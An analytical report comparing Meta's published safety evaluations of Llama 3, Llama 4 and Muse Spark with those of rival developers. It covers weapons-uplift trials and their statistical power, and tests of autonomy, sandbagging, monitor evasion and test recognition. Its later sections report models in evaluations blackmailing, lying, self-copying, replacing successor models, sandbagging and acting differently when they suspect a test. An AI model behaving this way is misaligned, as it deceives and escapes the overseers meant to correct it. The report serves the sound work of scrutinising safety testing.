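Without the scores, readers can't tell whether Meta's teams gained as much from Llama as OpenAI's biologists did from GPT-4, or gained nothing, because "no significant uplift" could describe either result.

Meta's design was still better than OpenAI's in some ways. OpenAI gave GPT-4 no browsing or data-analysis tools, and it acknowledged that such tools could have made the model considerably more useful. It also tested individuals, although groups have carried out some past bioterror attacks.

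Anthropic's study of Claude Opus 4 found clear uplift. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group and that their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures. Each group had only eight to ten people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

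This finding and Meta's could both be right. Claude Opus 4 came out in mid-2025, ten months after Llama 3.1, and Anthropic's participants had much longer to get help from it. Anthropic notes that within a year, Claude models went from scoring below leading experts on virology troubleshooting to comfortably beating them.

Anthropic also didn't rely on the trial alone. For some of its other tests, it published both the score and the level that would have worried it. In one test of 33 questions about biological weapons, the threshold was matching or beating human experts on at least 27. Claude Opus 4 beat them on 17. Anthropic cautions that the human grading of this test was unreliable, but readers can still see how far the model was from the threshold. Anthropic's results were mixed, and it chose the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule out the danger.

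### Hacking with and without Llama 3

Meta's cyber study had 62 volunteers, all Meta employees. Half were experts in offensive security, who break into systems for a living, usually to find weaknesses before criminals do. The other half had technical backgrounds but no security expertise, so these "novices" probably knew far more about computers than most people.

Wan and colleagues gave each participant an hour to attack a simulated target using the internet but no language model, then an hour to attack a different target of similar difficulty with Llama 3.1 405B. Each attack had four phases: exploring the network, identifying a weakness, exploiting it, and gaining greater control of the machine. The researchers recorded how many phases each person completed and how long they took.

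Comparing people with themselves is a sensible way to deal with large differences in skill. But all 62 went through the two stages in the same order, so the effect of Llama can't be separated from the effects of everything else that changed between the first hour and the second.

Wan and colleagues list several such changes. In the second stage, people could use methods they had just learned in the first, which would make Llama look more useful than it was. Some were short of time in the second stage because it overlapped with their meetings, and some were reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted the observers to have complete output. Both would make Llama look less useful. A slightly harder second target could also hide a real benefit. Without recruiting anyone else, Meta could have dealt with most of this by having half the volunteers start with Llama and using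 each target equally often in both stages.

With Llama, novices completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each one. Experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither difference in phases completed was statistically significant, because results varied widely from person to person.

Wan and colleagues call the uplift "negligible" at one point, which their data don't support. A 22% improvement would not be negligible if it were real, and the study could not establish whether it was. They are more accurate in their table of limitations, where they say that the study could detect only large effects.

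A better reason for reassurance is that no novice completed all the phases of either attack, even with Llama's help. This finding doesn't depend on comparing the two stages, so the problems with their order don't affect it. The experts were not very impressed either, and one said the AI was "as bad as I am" at that kind of challenge.

Most of Meta's automated tests gave similar results. In simulated ransomware attacks, Llama never broke into the target machine by itself. In the phishing simulation, human graders gave Llama 3.1 405B an average of 2.62 out of 5 for persuasiveness, slightly below the 2.90 they gave OpenAI's closed model GPT-4 Turbo.

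The phishing scores call for some caution. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Llama 3 70B was one of the attackers being compared, but also played the victim and judged the results. By its own judgment, it succeeded in 24% of its attempts, against 14% for the much larger 405B model. One possible explanation for this odd result is that the model was easier to persuade, or judged more generously, when the messages came from a copy of itself. The judge's scores correlated strongly with those of human graders (0.89), but the graders saw only ten test cases for each model.

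Meta also published a result that could count against releasing the model's weights. Llama 3.1 405B outperformed GPT-4 Turbo by more than 20% at exploiting deliberate security flaws in small programs. Wan and colleagues considered this incremental progress because the programs were far simpler than real software.

The closed developers' cyber evidence in the 2025 cards is more detailed in some respects. The Future of Life Institute records that OpenAI divided its 100 capture-the-flag challenges into high-school, university and professional levels, so readers can see roughly where o3 began to fail. But these challenges tested models working alone. When the institute looked for studies with human participants by seven AI companies in July 2025, it found only Anthropic's trial on biological weapons. Meta's 2024 work therefore included a participant study on cyber attacks, which none of its three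 rivals offered for their models a year later.

### What a null result can exclude

A null result, meaning one that isn't statistically significant, doesn't show that the model has no effect. How large an effect it can rule out depends on the number of participants and how widely their results vary.

Researchers often aim for 80% power, meaning that the study has an 80% chance of producing a significant result if the effect is as large as they have assumed. They combine this with a two-sided 5% test, which looks for a difference in either direction and gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is none. Under those conditions, the effect has to be about 2.8 times as large as the standard error, which measures how far the study's estimate is likely to be off by chance. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the test and 0.84 for the power.)

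Effects are easier to compare in standard deviations, which measure how widely results spread around their average. In Meta's cyber study, researchers measured each group of 31 people twice. The smallest effect they could reliably detect in one group is 2.8 ÷ √31, or about 0.5 standard deviations. For two separate groups of 25, as in OpenAI's study, it is 2.8 × √(2/25), or about 0.8.

The table applies the same reasoning to all four studies. It uses only their sample sizes, not the developers' own analyses.

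| Study | Design | Effect it could reliably detect | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, cyber attacks | 31 people measured twice, for novices and for experts | About 0.5 | Standard deviations of each person's change |
| GPT-4, biological threats | Two groups of 25, for students and for biologists | About 0.8 | Standard deviations of scores |
| Claude Opus 4, acquiring a biological weapon | Two groups of 8 to 10 | About 1.3 to 1.5 | Standard deviations of scores |
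| Llama 3, chemical and biological attacks | Unknown number of two-person teams | Unknown | Standard deviations of scores |

The first two rows use different units, so they don't show that Meta's study was more sensitive than OpenAI's. OpenAI compared different people, so its unit reflects how much people's scores vary. Meta compared each person's results from two stages, so its unit reflects how much the change between stages varies from person to person. Someone good at hacking will tend to do well in both stages, and subtracting the first result from the second cancels out that talent.

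The amount that cancels out depends on the correlation between people's results in the two stages. Suppose scores are equally spread in both stages. If the correlation is 0.8, so that people who do well in one stage usually do well in the other, 0.5 standard deviations of change is only about 0.3 standard deviations of the scores themselves, which would make Meta's study much more sensitive than OpenAI's. If the two results are uncorrelated, the figure is about 0.7, and Meta's study would be hardly more sensitive. Meta doesn't report the correlation, so nobody outside the company can convert one unit into the other.

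An effect of 0.8 standard deviations is large enough to lift an average participant above almost four-fifths of the people working without the model. A study with groups of 25 could easily miss a smaller improvement that still mattered, and OpenAI acknowledged that its sample allowed it to detect "only very large effect sizes". Unlike in this example, OpenAI tested for a difference in only one direction, which made an effect easier to detect, but it also corrected for multiple comparisons, which made it harder.

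Power describes what a study could be expected to find before anyone runs it. Once the results are in, a confidence interval is more useful, because it gives the range of effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. For example, two studies with groups of 25 could both find no significant benefit from the model but support different conclusions. If the people with the model do no better than the others, the 95% interval runs from about −0.55 to 0.55 standard deviations, which is fairly good evidence against a large benefit. If they do 0.3 standard deviations better, the interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.85, so a large benefit is still quite possible.

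In Meta's planning study, each two-person team produced only one plan and so counts as one observation. If Meta had recruited 60 people, for example, it would have had 30 teams, with 15 in each condition, and could have reliably detected only effects of about one standard deviation or more. Dividing the teams by model or type of weapon would make the groups smaller still. Meta cites the lack of significant uplift in these subgroups as support for its overall finding, but small subgroups will often show no significant uplift even when the model helps.

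Small studies can mislead in the other direction too. Anthropic's groups were too small to reveal anything but a very large effect, and the company reports a large one. But with so few people, a few unusually good or bad plans could change the averages a lot, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

### Uplift in a real laboratory

All of the weapons studies above asked people to write plans or answer questions. Carrying out a plan takes practical skills, such as keeping cells alive and recognising when something has gone wrong, which written scores may not measure well. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small pilot in which eight people followed basic laboratory procedures with or without Claude. Anthropic found no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, so there was little room for Claude to help.

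*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial that followed in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4. For eight weeks, participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together represent the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus that does not cause disease and gave participants goals but no instructions. The people assessing the results did not know who had used a model.

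Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or making success more than two and a half times as likely.

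Other results in the trial favoured the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less confidence than the comparison they registered in advance.

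The trial also shows why an unexplained power analysis shouldn't reassure readers. Before it began, Hong and colleagues calculated that about 150 people would give them 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. The tasks turned out to be much harder. With the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Readers know this because the researchers published their assumptions. Meta didn't publish its assumptions, though they may have been better.

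In Anthropic's trial, Claude Opus 4 greatly improved people's plans, but in this one a collection of models that included it made no clear difference to finished laboratory work. The tasks and participants differed, so the results can't be compared directly. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a better plan makes someone proportionately more able to make a weapon. Participants in the laboratory trial had particular trouble with molecular cloning, where the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

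The trial is mildly reassuring about Llama 3.1. If newer and stronger models gave novices only modest help in a laboratory, Llama 3.1 probably didn't give them much either. The trial supports Meta's 2024 conclusion, arguably better than Meta's own study does, because readers can see how uncertain the trial's result is. It applies less well to Meta's moderate-skill teams, because people with more training may be better at spotting a model's mistakes. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. Models have improved since mid-2025, and people are getting better at using them.

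### No comparable study for Llama 4

Meta published no participant study for Llama 4 in either domain. The "expert-designed" evaluations mentioned in the card may have involved participants, but Meta doesn't describe them. The Future of Life Institute found no participant studies from OpenAI or Google DeepMind in 2025 either, but those two companies published scores from automated tests, and Meta did not.

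The Llama 3 studies can reasonably be applied to Llama 4 only if Llama 4 was no better at the relevant tasks, and Meta doesn't claim this in the card. Anthropic's experience suggests that null results go out of date quickly, since its participants got substantial help with planning from Claude Opus 4, which was released only a month after Llama 4. Llama 4 was probably weaker than Claude Opus 4 and may have been much less useful, but to find out, Meta needed to repeat the six-hour exercise, for which it already had the scenarios and the scoring method.

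## Checking for tests of autonomy, AI research and deception

Besides testing whether people could misuse a model for weapons or cyber attacks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have tested for harm that a model could cause without a malicious user, for example by copying itself to another computer or misleading the people who supervise it. The only test of this kind that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 was of how well the model could hack by itself. In this area, the Llama 4 card also covers only the automation of cyber attacks.

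### What the tests measure

An autonomy evaluation tests whether a model can carry out long tasks, acquire resources or keep itself running without human help. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, asked GPT-4 to set up an open-source language model on a new server. The task involves ordinary steps, such as installing software and fixing errors, but a model that can complete it might also be able to install a copy of itself where its developer can't reach it.

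An AI research evaluation tests how much of the work of building AI systems a model can do. In MLE-bench, for example, a model attempts past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. It prepares the data, trains a model and earns a medal if its result would have placed high enough among the human entrants. Developers worry that a model that can do AI research could speed up AI development so much that new dangers would appear faster than anyone could test for them.

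Tests of deception check whether a model misleads its users or developers. Google DeepMind designed one in which a digital assistant has to sabotage a user's meeting and hide all the evidence. Deception also matters for the other tests in a system card, because a model that sandbags, or deliberately does badly, on a test of weapons knowledge would seem safer than it is.

Some of these tests measure the model's ability to misbehave by instructing it to do so. Others measure its propensity by giving it a goal and an opportunity to misbehave, then recording how often it does so without being told to. A model's skill at deception does not determine how often it attempts it.

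### Early tests of autonomy, 2023 and 2024

OpenAI's GPT-4 system card of March 2023 describes ARC's work. ARC connected early versions of the model to a program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC assessed whether such a model, given a little money and an account with a language-model provider, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. It found the model ineffective at this.

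In the card's best-known episode, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC's researchers carried out some of the steps for the model, so the episode is poor evidence of autonomy, but it shows that GPT-4 would deceive a person to finish a task.

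Meta released Llama 2 four months later and reported no test of autonomy. This was not unusual, since only one or two companies had published such a test by then.

Anthropic's March 2024 model card for Claude 3 describes five tasks related to a model surviving and spreading by itself. Claude passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and passing half of the tasks would have been a warning sign. Claude 3 Opus failed at least three of the five. It succeeded at a simplified version of one, in which it had to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service.

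OpenAI gave GPT-4o a similar end-to-end task 100 times. The model completed some of the steps but never the whole task. METR, which had grown out of ARC's testing team, ran its own autonomy tests on GPT-4o. Apollo Research, which specialises in tests of deception, judged that the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. OpenAI published these results in August 2024, three months after it released GPT-4o and two weeks after Meta released Llama 3.1.

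Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models for "self-proliferation", its name for much the same ability, and for "self-reasoning", which includes a model's ability to work out facts about its own situation and change that situation. The Gemini 1.5 technical report includes results for that model. Like GPT-4o, the models could do parts of the tasks but seldom completed a whole one.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all found that their models fell short in these tests. The results still gave later tests a baseline and showed what the models had failed to do. Meta's only comparable result was that Llama 3.1 never broke into the target machine by itself in simulated ransomware attacks. This tested autonomy only in hacking, and a model that failed for lack of hacking skill could still be capable of other autonomous tasks, such as renting a server.

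### The 2025 reports on AI research and deception

By spring 2025 the closed developers had moved from testing whether a model could survive on its own to testing whether it could do the work of their own researchers. The Future of Life Institute lists five tests that OpenAI reported for o3, including answering interview questions for research engineers, reproducing code changes that OpenAI's staff had made, and replicating published AI papers.

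METR tested o3 separately and estimated that it succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person roughly an hour and a half. METR also found that o3 cheated in 1% to 2% of its attempts, usually by exploiting the way the task was scored.

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on RE-Bench, an open-source set of research engineering problems with results from human experts for comparison. On most of the problems, the model's best attempts scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solution. This doesn't mean the model was as good as a researcher, because RE-Bench problems take hours and come with a clear score to improve, while much real research consists of working out what to measure.

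Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on two internal suites of AI research tasks, on a data-cleaning task from METR, and on the 42 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. It also surveyed its staff about how useful the model was. Claude Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 of the 42 SWE-bench problems, below Anthropic's threshold of half.

The research on deception was newer and less settled. The Future of Life Institute calls Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4 the first comprehensive one in the industry. The assessment covers hidden goals, self-preservation, sandbagging and subtle sabotage, among other things. In one fictional scenario, Claude learned from company emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs, even though it had also read that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic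 had built the scenario to leave few other options, so the 84% rate does not apply to ordinary use.

Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic against releasing it because of its high rate of strategic deception. Apollo also tested OpenAI's o3, which in one case raised its computing budget from 100 credits to 500 after being told not to change it, then lied about it.

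### What outsiders found in Llama 3.1

Because anyone could download Llama 3.1, other researchers ran some of the missing tests. In December 2024 Apollo published a study of scheming in six leading models. Apollo gave each model a goal, then let the model discover that its developers wanted something else. It looked for scheming such as disabling a monitoring system or trying to copy the model's own weights to another server. Llama 3.1 405B was one of five that schemed in at least one scenario, along with o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

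In the same month, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that the smaller Llama 3.1 70B had made a working copy of itself in half of their trials. The task was much easier than ARC's because they had given the model the files it needed to copy and a program for running commands. The model also didn't need money or a new server, and it didn't have to avoid detection.

Both studies found behaviour that readers of Meta's documents would have had no reason to expect, and both came out months after Meta had published the weights. Neither study shows that Llama 3.1 was dangerous. Apollo's scenarios were artificial, and some included an instruction to the model to pursue its goal at all costs.

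### Arguments for leaving the tests out

Meta hasn't explained the omission, but there are three plausible defences. One is that the Llama models were too weak to be dangerous in these ways, which was probably true of Llama 3.1. Meta called the largest version comparable to GPT-4, which ARC had found ineffective at surviving by itself. If the stronger models of mid-2024 couldn't do this either, Llama 3.1 was unlikely to succeed.

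Meta didn't make this argument, though it could have done so in a paragraph citing its rivals' system cards. The argument also depends on someone having done the testing, because if every developer relied on the others, nobody would know when models had become capable enough to worry about.

In June 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma 2, an open-weight model whose largest version had 27 billion parameters, a fifteenth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Its technical report includes tests of self-proliferation and persuasion. This is the closest precedent for what Meta might have done, and it shows that the tests were practical even for a model of that size.

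Llama 4 was further behind its rivals. It trailed o3, which OpenAI released eleven days later, and it lacked the long step-by-step reasoning that had made models like o3 better at extended tasks. Llama 4 is very unlikely to have come close to any company's threshold for AI research.

But a model that is weaker in general may not be weaker at everything, so it may still be worth testing. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) includes Llama 4 Maverick in a chart of biology results. Llama 4 Maverick scored 26.1% on the virology test, above the experts' average of 22.1% that Anthropic had used as a threshold, but well below Muse Spark's 49.7%.

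A model's weakness is also a poor reason to skip propensity tests. In figures that Meta published in 2026, Muse Spark was behind GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 at programming, but it took harmful actions in almost half of cases in a test similar to Anthropic's blackmail scenario, while the other two models took none. A weak model that behaves badly may do little damage, but someone who builds a product on it would still want to know.

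Another defence is that these risks were speculative. In July 2024 this was a reasonable view of deception, since Apollo's study had not yet appeared and researchers disagreed about whether a language model could have aims of its own. Even in 2026, Meta described its analysis of such threats as nascent. But uncertainty about a risk is a better reason to hold off on setting a threshold than to skip the tests, which were the main way to reduce that uncertainty. By April 2025, all three closed developers were reporting such tests.

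Meta's Frontier AI Framework covered only catastrophic outcomes in cyber security and in chemical and biological weapons. This is a third possible defence, but it cannot explain the contents of the Llama 3.1 documents, which predate Meta's adoption of the framework in February 2025. It may explain the Llama 4 card, though not why Meta chose that scope two months earlier. Companies can also test for things their frameworks don't cover. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported on scheming in 2025 without rating it under their frameworks.

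The argument from weakness is the strongest of the three, but it justifies leaving out the AI research tests much better than the deception tests. The omission for Llama 3.1 looks minor in hindsight. It is harder to excuse for Llama 4, because RE-Bench was already public and several outside groups had shown how to test for scheming.

### Meta's tests of AI research ability in 2026

Since Muse Spark, Meta has tested for autonomy, AI research ability and deception under the heading of loss of control. Its tests of Muse Spark's AI research ability had three levels of difficulty. The first tested programming with the same hard SWE-bench problems that Anthropic used, each of which would take a professional more than an hour. The second used the 30 MLE-bench competitions that OpenAI had chosen for its own system cards. The third was AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks taken from recent research papers.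 The model receives no starting code and has to come up with an idea, run experiments and refine the result. Its score depends on how close it gets to the best published human result.

Muse Spark fell short at each stage. It solved 42.9% of the hard programming problems, while Meta considered about 50% necessary for real progress towards automating research. It won a medal in 15.8% of attempts on MLE-bench, against a mark of 60%. It had up to 24 hours for each competition but stopped after about four on average. It beat the best published result on five of the 20 research tasks, but on two of those it did so in less than half of its attempts.

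Three months later, Meta reported that Muse Spark 1.1 had passed one of these marks. The table compares the two models on this and other loss-of-control tests that the rest of this section explains.

| Test | Muse Spark (April 2026) | Muse Spark 1.1 (July 2026) | Meta's mark for concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems | 42.9% | 24 of 42 solved at least once (57%) | About 50% |
| MLE-bench, any medal | 15.8% | Not among the tests listed | 60% |
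| AIRS-Bench, better than the best published result | 5 of 20 | 7 of 20 | None given |
| Hidden task and main task both done, with a monitor reading the model's reasoning | Below 2% | 6.8% | 60% |
| Finding and overcoming hidden limits in its environment | 4 of 11 | 7 of 11 | Not reached |
| Harmful actions to protect itself or its goal | 47.7% | 1.1% | None given |

When Muse Spark 1.1 passed the programming mark, Meta ran further tests of long tasks, found that the model still couldn't sustain research work reliably, and kept the rating at "moderate or lower". This is a sensible use of the mark, since Meta had said from the start that the marks inform its judgment and don't decide the rating automatically. However, Meta doesn't list MLE-bench among the AI research tests for Muse Spark 1.1. The earlier Muse Spark had been furthest from the mark on that test, so readers can't see how much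 of the gap the new model closed.

### Tests of hiding and sandbagging

In the other half of its loss-of-control assessment, Meta tested whether a model could deceive the people or programs that check it. It used SHADE-Arena, a set of 26 challenges in which a model must complete an ordinary task and a secret one while another model monitors it for suspicious behaviour.

Muse Spark completed both the secret task and the ordinary one 36.2% of the time when there was no monitor. This fell to 8.8% with a monitor that could see its actions and answers, and to below 2% when the monitor could also read its reasoning. Muse Spark often finished the secret task and then abandoned the ordinary one, which is likely to attract attention.

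Muse Spark 1.1 was better at hiding than Muse Spark, though still far from Meta's threshold. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, the figure rose from below 2% for Muse Spark to 6.8% for Muse Spark 1.1. The scorecards in the two reports give 8.8% and 6.8%, which could be mistaken for a small improvement, but these scores aren't comparable because the monitor behind the 8.8% couldn't read the model's reasoning.

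In its sandbagging tests, Meta first told Muse Spark to do badly on chemistry and biology questions but to answer general knowledge questions normally. Its chemistry and biology scores fell by about 32 percentage points, while its general knowledge scores hardly changed. When Meta also asked it to hide what it was doing, a simple monitor reading its reasoning still caught more than 90% of cases.

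Meta then put pressure on the model without instructions, for instance by telling it that earlier versions had been shut down for showing too much expertise. Scores fell by two to four points on average, and the drop was statistically significant on two of the six question sets, both of which tested weapons-related knowledge. Apollo found a higher rate of underperformance, 32%, in its own tests, which stated explicitly how the scores would affect the model's release.

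These drops are small, and Meta gives two good reasons to think they didn't distort its weapons results. Nobody threatened the model in the real tests, and its scores matched those of similar models. Meta also acknowledges that a sufficiently clever model could choose its scores to look plausible, and that behavioural tests alone can't rule this out. Meta reported no check for sandbagging for Llama 4.

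### What Muse Spark did under pressure

The least reassuring results are about models' tendency to act harmfully. In the Agentic Misalignment test, a model that manages a company's email learns that the company plans to replace it or change its goal. It can prevent this only by blackmail, corporate espionage or letting someone die. Muse Spark took a harmful action in 47.7% of the 234 cases, about as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro (51.5%).

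Apollo reported similar behaviour. When given a goal but no strong pressure to achieve it, Muse Spark acted covertly in 8% of cases on average. The rate was highest on impossible programming tasks, where it falsely claimed to have finished in 30% of cases. Under strong pressure, it often copied itself to another server and replaced the model that was meant to succeed it. Meta doesn't give a rate for this, though its report includes many other figures.

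Meta rated loss of control "moderate or lower" despite these results, because the scenarios were artificial, the model lacked the skill to evade monitoring, and its users could not give it tools for acting on the outside world. The last reason stopped applying in July, when Meta began offering Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers with such tools. By then the rate of harmful actions in the email test had fallen to 1.1%.

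Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, ran a broader test called PropensityBench on Muse Spark. Each scenario offers the model a safe tool and a dangerous one that would work equally well, then adds pressure over twelve messages. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* gives examples of the dangerous choice, such as overriding an industrial safety warning or hacking a competitor's network. The university, which helped develop the test, counts 5,874 scenarios, while Meta counts 979. The figures would match if the university counted each of Meta's scenarios six times, once for each of six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of money.

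Muse Spark chose the dangerous tool 24.5% of the time, most often when short of time. According to the University of Maryland, this is a lower propensity than current state-of-the-art models show. The evidence for this is limited because Scale AI had not tested any of the three models that Meta used for comparison. The most recent models with scores were the older GPT-5.2, at 34.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro, at 52.9%.

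Muse Spark's stated plans matched its actions only 55% of the time, and someone reading its reasoning would have missed a quarter of its misaligned choices. These results weaken some of Meta's reassurances, because Meta relies on the model's reasoning to detect hiding and sandbagging. Meta put them in a separate chapter on the model's behaviour, not in the loss-of-control assessment, so someone who reads only the risk ratings will miss them.

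### A model that recognises tests

Tests of propensity assume that the model behaves as it would in real use. Apollo found that Muse Spark recognised its tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. The model often called a scenario an "alignment test", sometimes named Apollo, and reasoned that it should behave well because it was being tested. Apollo therefore considered its results on covert action hard to interpret, and the true rate could be higher than 8%.

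Meta searched Muse Spark's reasoning for signs that the model had identified a task as a possible evaluation. It found them in an average of 17.6% of cases on well-known public tests, compared with 1.0% on Meta's unpublished ones. The training data may have included material about the public tests, or Meta's own scenarios may be more realistic. On the chemical and biological tests, the highest rate was 2.1%.

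Meta then checked whether the model behaved differently when it voiced suspicion, and found that it did in three tests. In one, which measures whether a model declines to answer questions that have no answer, Muse Spark correctly declined in 86% of the cases where it voiced suspicion, but in only 56% of the others. In its summary, Meta reports three affected evaluations out of 20, but the analysis covers ten. The larger total seems to include tests in which the model showed no awareness, so three out of ten is the fairer figure.

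Meta concluded that the problem did not affect its decision to release the model. This conclusion is convincing for the weapons tests, where suspicion was rare, but less convincing for the deception tests, where suspicion was common and a model has the most reason to behave differently.

The same problem affects the improvement in Muse Spark 1.1. In the email test, the new model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 75% of cases. It took harmful actions in 0.3% of those cases and 4.1% of the rest, according to Meta's published results. Even 4.1% is far below the earlier model's 47.7%, so most of the improvement is probably real. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and the cases in which it voiced no suspicion may have differed in other ways.

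Meta's averages across tests are less informative because each covers a different set of tests. Average suspicion rose from 10.9% for Muse Spark to 27.9% for Muse Spark 1.1, but the email test accounts for most of the rise. On DeceptionBench, a public test that appears in both reports, suspicion fell from about 36% to 29%.

### Comparison with the closed developers in 2026

Meta now tests AI research ability, largely with its rivals' methods. MLE-bench came from OpenAI, the email test from Anthropic, and several tests of stealth from Google DeepMind. Sharing tests makes the results easier to compare, though not perfectly comparable. Meta measured a medal rate of 18.6% for GPT-5.4 on MLE-bench, while OpenAI's own card gives 23.3%, probably because the two companies connected the model to different tools. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52.0% and 40.7%, but Meta found that they sometimes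 seemed to have memorized winning entries, which accounts for part of their lead over Muse Spark.

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model scored too high on most of its automated tests of AI research for them to rule out a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, none of whom thought that the model could soon replace a junior researcher. Meta's tests could still rule out that level of ability because Muse Spark was a weaker model. Its score on the hard programming problems was equivalent to 18 out of 42, close to Claude Opus 4's score a year earlier.

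Meta does not run the full set of tests on every model. For Muse Spark's Contemplating mode, it tested for sandbagging but ruled out the risks from AI research and from evading monitors by argument, because people could use this mode only through a chat window. For Muse Glimmer, it inferred the whole loss-of-control rating from Muse Spark's. The email test gives reason for caution about such inferences, because training changed Muse Spark's propensities so much within three months, and Glimmer's may not match those of the model it imitates.

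Meta also gives Muse Wonder, the stronger closed model it introduced in October 2026, a loss-of-control rating of "moderate or lower" in its model card, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). Meta built the model to work on long software projects and to keep going when it meets obstacles, two abilities that tests of autonomy and AI research measure. At release, Meta promised that a full report with further safety evaluations would follow soon.

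## Judging how hard the testers tried

A model can do badly on a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to bring it out. Trying to bring it out is called elicitation. Testers can use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, give it tools, write better prompts, let it try many times or train it further on the task. People who want to misuse a model can do many of the same things, so a developer who skips them will tend to underestimate the danger.

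Elicitation can change scores a lot. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study that put Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with light elicitation and at 62.2% with heavy elicitation. That is only one model on one benchmark, but according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found in 2024 that elicitation changed results much more than the choice of model version did on certain tasks where a model acts by itself. A difference between scores in two companies' cards may therefore reflect how the models were tested as much as the models themselves.

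Weak elicitation nearly always makes a model look safer than it is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore treats the worst behaviour that testers find as a lower bound on the harm a model could do, and warns that current tests generally cannot rule out a harmful capability. How hard the testers tried matters most when a model falls short of a dangerous level. If it reaches that level even in a half-hearted test, a more determined test would probably only confirm the result.

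### What the 2025 cards disclosed

In its July 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute recorded what each developer disclosed about most of these methods. In its entries, a helpful-only model is a version trained to follow instructions without refusing. Pass@30 is the share of tasks a model solves at least once in 30 attempts, and pass@1 is its success rate on a single attempt.

| Method | Claude Opus 4 | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 |
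|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | Yes | Yes | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Tools and agent software | Described for several cyber tests and for automated biology tests | Described for several cyber and AI research tests | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Repeated attempts | Pass@30 on hacking challenges; pass@5 on long virology answers | Pass@12 on hacking challenges; often pass@1 on AI research | None mentioned | None mentioned |
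| Training on the task | None mentioned | None reported | None mentioned | None mentioned |

The gap in 2025 was between Anthropic and OpenAI on one side and Google DeepMind and Meta on the other. Meta's decision to publish its weights doesn't explain this gap, because Google DeepMind's entries are the same as Meta's and Gemini is a closed model.

A company marked "None mentioned" may still have made an effort. Google DeepMind reported Gemini's best attempts on the research problems in RE-Bench, which implies that the model had more than one try at each. It also tested Gemini on dozens of hacking challenges, which a model can hardly attempt without some way of running commands. Llama 4 probably needed the same for the cyber challenges that Meta built. Google DeepMind at least published scores, which readers can treat as minimums, whereas Meta published neither Llama 4's scores nor a description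 of the effort behind them.

### Versions that do not refuse

Refusals can hide a model's capabilities. Suppose a model could correctly answer 60% of the questions in a test on weapons but refuses half of them at random. If the testers mark refusals as wrong, it scores 30%, but someone who got around the refusals could still get correct answers to 60% of the questions.

In their review for FAR.AI, Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should test models before and after adding safeguards. They argue that a model with dangerous abilities and reliable refusals might be acceptable as a restricted hosted service, but that its developer should not release the weights. A developer who tested only the version with safeguards could not tell this model from a harmless one.

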